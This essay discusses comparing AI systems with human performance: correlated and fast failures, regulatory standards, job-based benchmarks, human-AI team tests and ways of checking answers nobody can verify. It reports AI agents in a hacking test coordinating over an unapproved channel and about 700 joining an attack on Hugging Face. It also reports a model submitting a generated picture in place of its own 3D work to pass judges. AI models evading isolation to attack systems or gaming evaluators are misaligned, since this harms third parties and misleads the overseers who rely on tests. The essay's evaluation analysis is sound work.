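Whether mistakes happen all at once matters little if each does the same harm regardless of the others, but it matters a great deal if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. A shop chain that undercharges 10,000 customers on one day loses about as much as one that undercharges 100 customers a day for 100 days. But if a city's hospitals can treat 100 extra patients a day, 10,000 at once would overwhelm them. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, the average harm from the copies is about 99 times the harm from the independent people.

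People don't always fail independently either. Black ice can cause many crashes in one morning, and doctors who learned from the same textbook may share its errors. Engineers can correct a fault in all identical copies of an AI system with one update, while 10,000 drivers would each have to learn the lesson. But an update can also introduce a new fault in all the copies at once.

### Speed and coordination

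The human standard also usually assumes that the machine works at about a person's pace. Suppose a clerk makes 60 decisions an hour, gets 1% of them wrong, and has a supervisor who needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the work. The clerk will make about 0.1 mistakes on average in that time. A machine with the same error rate that works a thousand times as fast will make about 100. If the supervisor can stop the machine but can't reverse its decisions, the machine is much more dangerous than the clerk, even though their error rates are the same.

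Machines can also work together in ways that people would find difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

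Human employees can conspire too, but 700 strangers would need time to find and trust each other, and one of them would probably tell somebody. One incident can't show how often agents coordinate like this, but it is strong evidence that testers can't assume agents will act separately just because someone meant to separate them. A safety test that compares one agent at a time with one careful person cannot detect this risk.

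### Why keep a human standard?

Despite these problems, the human standard has advantages. People have some idea of what to expect from a careful driver, whereas few can judge a rate of 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. Courts have experience applying such standards to people. In the British department's research, members of the public could readily describe "careful and competent" driving, although they found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

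A human standard also guards against demanding perfection from machines while people do worse. Suppose that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some region, that machines available today would cause 800, and that much better machines will arrive in five years. Waiting for the better machines would cost

5 × (1,000 − 800) = 1,000 lives

if the first machines could have replaced all the drivers at once. The department makes a similar argument when it warns that a higher standard could delay vehicles that would make the roads safer.

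However, the department cites research suggesting that a standard above careful and competent drivers could considerably increase public support. If people refuse to use machines that are only slightly safer than human drivers, a lower standard may not save many lives. A regulator could start with the human standard and raise it as the technology improves, which would avoid most of the delay.

### A human floor and separate limits

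A better rule would require AI to perform at least as well as people and set separate limits on failures that people do not have. The new UN rules for self-driving vehicles combine two conditions in a similar way. The January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted the rules in June. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after deployment and let auditors check how they manage safety.

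The UN rules leave some room in how to apply the comparison with human drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal to let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours, as long as they explain their choice. "Unreasonable risk" also needs a more precise definition before anyone can test for it.

A city that wants AI systems to answer emergency calls, for example, could use this rule:

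| Part of the rule | What the city could require |
|---|---|
| Human floor | At least as many correct decisions as trained, attentive call handlers, for each main type of call |
| Limit on shared failure | No single fault may affect more than 5% of calls at once |
| Limit on speed | A person can stop the system before it mishandles more than 20 calls |
| Limit on coordination | Copies can't exchange messages except through a channel that staff monitor |

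The floor applies to each type of call separately. Otherwise, a system could make up for missed heart attacks by handling minor injuries very well. The other limits apply even if the system is far better than people on average. The city could meet the limit on shared failure by giving each update to a few call centres first and keeping enough staff to take over.

Splitting the calls between two different systems would give the city fewer total breakdowns but almost twice as many days with some kind of breakdown. Suppose each system handles half the calls and fails completely on 1% of days, independently of the other. The chance that both fail on the same day is only 0.01%, but the chance that at least one fails, and at least half the calls go wrong, is about 2%. The city would also have to test whether the systems fail independently, since models from different developers sometimes make the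 same mistakes.

Such limits don't have to bring back the demand for perfection, because each can allow a stated amount of harm. The city already accepts some risk that a storm or power cut will disrupt its call centres, and it could use that level of risk as a guide to how often it will accept a large failure of the AI system.

Requiring human-level performance can also be too strict where no competent person is available. If a village has no doctor, a diagnostic system that is worse than a doctor may still save lives. The health authority should compare the system with the care the villagers actually get, and still limit how many of them a single fault can harm.

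## What human targets encourage, and how to test beyond human ability

Regulators can treat human performance as a minimum, but AI developers often treat it as a target. Some researchers think this target steers developers towards building machines that replace people. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) traces the habit to Turing's imitation game. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker used to do, from augmentation, in which it helps the worker do more. A bulldozer, for example, augments someone who had only a shovel.

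Brynjolfsson argues that developers aim to match human abilities, and that machines that do so can replace workers. Replaced workers, he argues, lose bargaining power and so depend on the machines' owners for a share of the gains. He also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation in the long run. To support this, he imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, including pottery and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots, but their health and living standards would have remained far below ours.

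In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) apply the argument to benchmarks. Most benchmarks test a model on its own, so in their view developers improve what it can do alone and neglect how well it works with people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They would keep tests of AI working alone but object that researchers often treat these as the only tests worth running.

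The second step is weaker than it looks. Brynjolfsson himself points out that an AI system that reads mammograms better than a radiologist can't do a radiologist's 26 other tasks. Such a system may help radiologists instead of replacing them. A machine also doesn't have to be like a person to replace one. Automatic telephone exchanges connect calls faster than any operator could, and they put operators out of work.

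### Do benchmarks steer development?

The first step is a causal claim, and part of it is well supported. Contestants built whole systems around ARC-AGI-3's games, and they probably would not have done so without the benchmark and its prizes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, much as American schools prepare students for the SAT, a college entrance exam.

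This shows that benchmarks influence which tasks models become good at. The replacement argument also requires that comparing AI with people moves developers from augmentation to automation, and there is much less evidence for that. Kulveit and colleagues cite a paper about an image-recognition contest to support their claim that benchmarks steer progress. They also note that economists rarely study how leaderboards and benchmark design affect the direction of research.

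Brynjolfsson names several other possible causes of the same result. Labour is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget. Managers can easily test a machine that takes over one existing task, whereas augmentation may require them to reorganise the work. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains, which favours a business with few employees. These incentives would remain even if every benchmark tested people and AI together.

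Figures on how people use AI don't clearly show that it is replacing human work either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its models augment people's work in 52% of the tasks they bring, up from 47% in 2025, although most benchmarks still test AI alone. The estimate covers one company's users and relies on automatic classification. The share might also have risen faster with different benchmarks.

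A better test would compare similar fields. If some leaderboards began to score people and AI working together while others didn't, researchers could check whether models then improved more at asking useful questions in the first group. Benchmarks probably steer developers towards the tasks they contain, but without such evidence we don't know how much they add to the other reasons for replacing workers.

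### Two tests built from human jobs

Two benchmarks compare AI directly with paid professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 |
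| Where they come from | Professionals devised them from their own work | Clients had paid freelancers to do them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. For GDPval, the professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and the judges worked in the same occupation. The judges compared unlabelled pieces of work and spent more than an hour on each comparison. Even so, two judges agreed only 71% of the time, so part of any result reflects the choice of judges.

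The Remote Labor Index compares an AI's work with what a freelancer delivered to the client. The Decoder reports that 358 freelancers supplied projects worth $144,000 in total. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute the much lower scores partly to the projects' length and partly to their content. Many of the projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI systems handle less well than text.

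Human time is also a poor predictor of whether models can complete these projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, success rates rose slightly as projects took people longer. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a person can do fairly quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time horizon mainly assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is roughly true for software but not for this kind of work.

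The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to agree with people about older models' work, then tried it on newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

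A high score on either test would not show that AI can do a whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people, and their instructions supply context that an employee would often have to find. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

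### Work that nobody is paid for

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the largest sectors of the US economy, then chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. This is a sensible way to find work that matters to today's economy. It also limits the test to tasks that people are already paid to do, and the Remote Labor Index has the same limit.

Such a list leaves out some unpaid work, such as helping a parent understand a hospital letter, and work that no person can do, such as the plant controller's. No occupation on the list would cover reading every medical record in a country overnight and finding a side effect that occurs in one patient in a million. If the ancient Greeks had chosen test tasks by wages, they might have included bloodletting, but not vaccination, because nobody knew how to do it yet.

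Tests based on human occupations can miss dangerous abilities for the same reason. No employer pays people to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so a list of occupations would not have led anyone to test whether AI agents can do it.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because they could replace the human work used for comparison with work from ever stronger models. That would remove the ceiling on quality, whereas ARC-AGI-3 keeps one by capping the credit for playing more efficiently than people. But GDPval's tasks would still come from existing jobs, such as writing legal briefs. To find other abilities, designers have to start from problems that people would like to solve, whether or not solving them is anyone's job.

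### Who needs the human comparison?

One defence of tests built from human jobs is that people need to know what AI can automate. A student deciding whether to train as an animator wants to know whether clients will accept a machine's animation instead. Governments need the same information to plan retraining before jobs disappear. The abstract of *Remote Labor Index* gives this as a purpose of the benchmark.

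Patwardhan and colleagues add that statistics on the use of AI come too late, because technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy. A test of ability can give an earlier warning. Refusing to measure automation would not prevent it. Companies would still run their own tests, so the refusal would mainly keep workers from seeing automation coming.

This defence justifies testing AI against professionals, but it doesn't justify using the result alone to decide whom to replace. A model may do better than an employee but much worse than the employee working with the model. An employer can't know whether the pair would do better without testing them together.

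### Testing people and AI together

A test of people and AI as a team is often called a centaur evaluation. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the test's designer has to specify who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real faults from public software projects. The designer should choose the faults before finding out who can repair them, so that the choice doesn't predetermine the result. Programmers then work on some faults alone and on others with a model, in random order, and nobody gets the same fault twice. The model also tries the faults alone. All attempts have fixed limits on time and computing, and the reviewers don't know who made each repair.

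Suppose that two models produce these results:

| Share of faults repaired | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 50% | 50% |
| Model alone | 60% | 55% |
| Both together | 58% | 68% |

Both models help the programmer, A by 8 percentage points and B by 18. But only the team with B does better than either member alone, with a gain of 68 − 55 = 13 points over the better one. The programmer and A together score two points lower than A alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, calls a gain over the human alone augmentation and a gain over the better of the two alone synergy, and treats synergy as the stricter criterion. A leaderboard of models working alone would put A first. An employer who saw only the top two rows might replace the programmer with either model, but replacing the programmer with B would lose the 13-point gain.

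Haupt and Brynjolfsson would also vary how much of the person's time the team gets. They write the result as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget, L is the person's time in minutes and Y is the team's performance. If 20 more minutes raised the result with B from 68% to 74%, each minute would add 0.3 points, which the employer could compare with the programmer's wage. Kulveit and colleagues would also test the programmers without AI before and after the experiment, to see whether they had learned from the model.

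In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), models alone solved 0.67% of the programming tasks, 45 experienced programmers working alone solved 18.89%, and programmers with AI solved 31.11%. But the study kept only types of task on which leading models almost always failed, and added tedious parts to slow down people working without AI. It shows that there are tasks on which programmers with AI can do better than either alone, but it can't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary programming.

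On other tasks, the team does worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, AI with 73%, and the team with 90%. People who knew more about the task were probably better at judging when to overrule the AI. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the analysis found that teams generally do poorly at making judgments and better at creating things.

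*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best model is also the best assistant. Each model did seven work tasks itself, then wrote advice for a weaker model that did the same tasks. The model that did best alone was beaten as an adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with any model's advice. This is good evidence that doing a task and helping with it are different abilities, though a person might use the advice differently from a weak model, for instance by ignoring the bad parts.

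One reason the best model can be a poor teammate is that its mistakes are hard to predict, as Kulveit and colleagues note, citing a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. Suppose that a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly. Model A is right in 85% of cases but gives no sign of which ones. Model B is right in 99% of one half and 65% of the other, an average of 82%, and says which half a case belongs to. The doctor does best to accept all of A's answers, which gives 85%. With B, she can accept the reliable half and diagnose the rest herself:

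0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%

The less accurate model therefore makes the better team.

Joint tests cost more than automatic ones. With 100 independent attempts in each of two arms and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a useful improvement. People also differ in how well they work with AI, and their skill changes with practice. Kulveit and colleagues would use cheap tests of AI alone to screen models, simulated users to improve them, and real people mainly before deployment. They warn that simulated users may not get tired or show biases as real users do.

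Programmers who still work without AI are also becoming hard to find. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the newest model with people who use the previous one. If the newest model alone did as well as the newest model with a person, the person would no longer add anything to that kind of task.

### When no person has the answer

All these tests rely on people who can recognise good work. For some problems, nobody can supply the answer or say whether a given answer is right just by looking at it. Testers can then use problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, in effect, that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another fifth power. Nearly two centuries later, a computer search found

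27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can confirm with a calculator that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, without knowing how the computer found the numbers.

Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems applies the same idea to current models. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and other mathematicians can check a proposed proof even if they could not have found it. Programs such as Lean can also verify every step of some proofs. Difficulty is still measured against human effort, roughly by how long a problem has been open, but this is a poor measure for problems that hardly anyone has tried.

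A correct proof can still prove the wrong statement if someone made a mistake when translating the problem into Lean. Checking a proof also doesn't show that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which is useful but different from solving an open problem. Low scores are also hard to interpret, since some of the problems may be impossible to solve with any known method.

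Consistency checks can reveal errors even when nobody can verify the answers themselves, because contradictory answers cannot all be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a strong chess engine could give opposite evaluations of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again in future years, although a record can only improve.

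A failed consistency check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. These checks also miss every error that the system makes consistently. For example, a system that forecasts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain in a desert passes because the probabilities add up to 100%, even though rain there is unlikely. If developers use these checks as a target, they may train a model to stop contradicting itself without making it more accurate.

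Predictions can expose consistent errors, because testers can compare them with what happens later. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a system gives ten events a 90% chance each and eight of them happen, its score is

(8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.17

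Lower scores are better, and a system that always said 50% would score 0.25. The outcome can also be the result of an experiment. In a long-running contest called CASP, entrants predict protein shapes before laboratories publish them, so no human expert has to judge which prediction looks right. The contest can't reveal errors about proteins whose shapes no laboratory can determine.

Errors about rare events are also easy to miss. Suppose that a system gives each of 50 dams a 0.1% chance of failing within a year, but the true chance is 1%. The probability that none of them fails in that year is

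0.99^50 ≈ 61%

so the system would probably look right although it understated the danger tenfold. A prediction can also change what happens. If engineers reinforce a dam because a system gave it a 90% chance of failing, the dam will probably stand, and the warning will count as a mistake even if it was correct.
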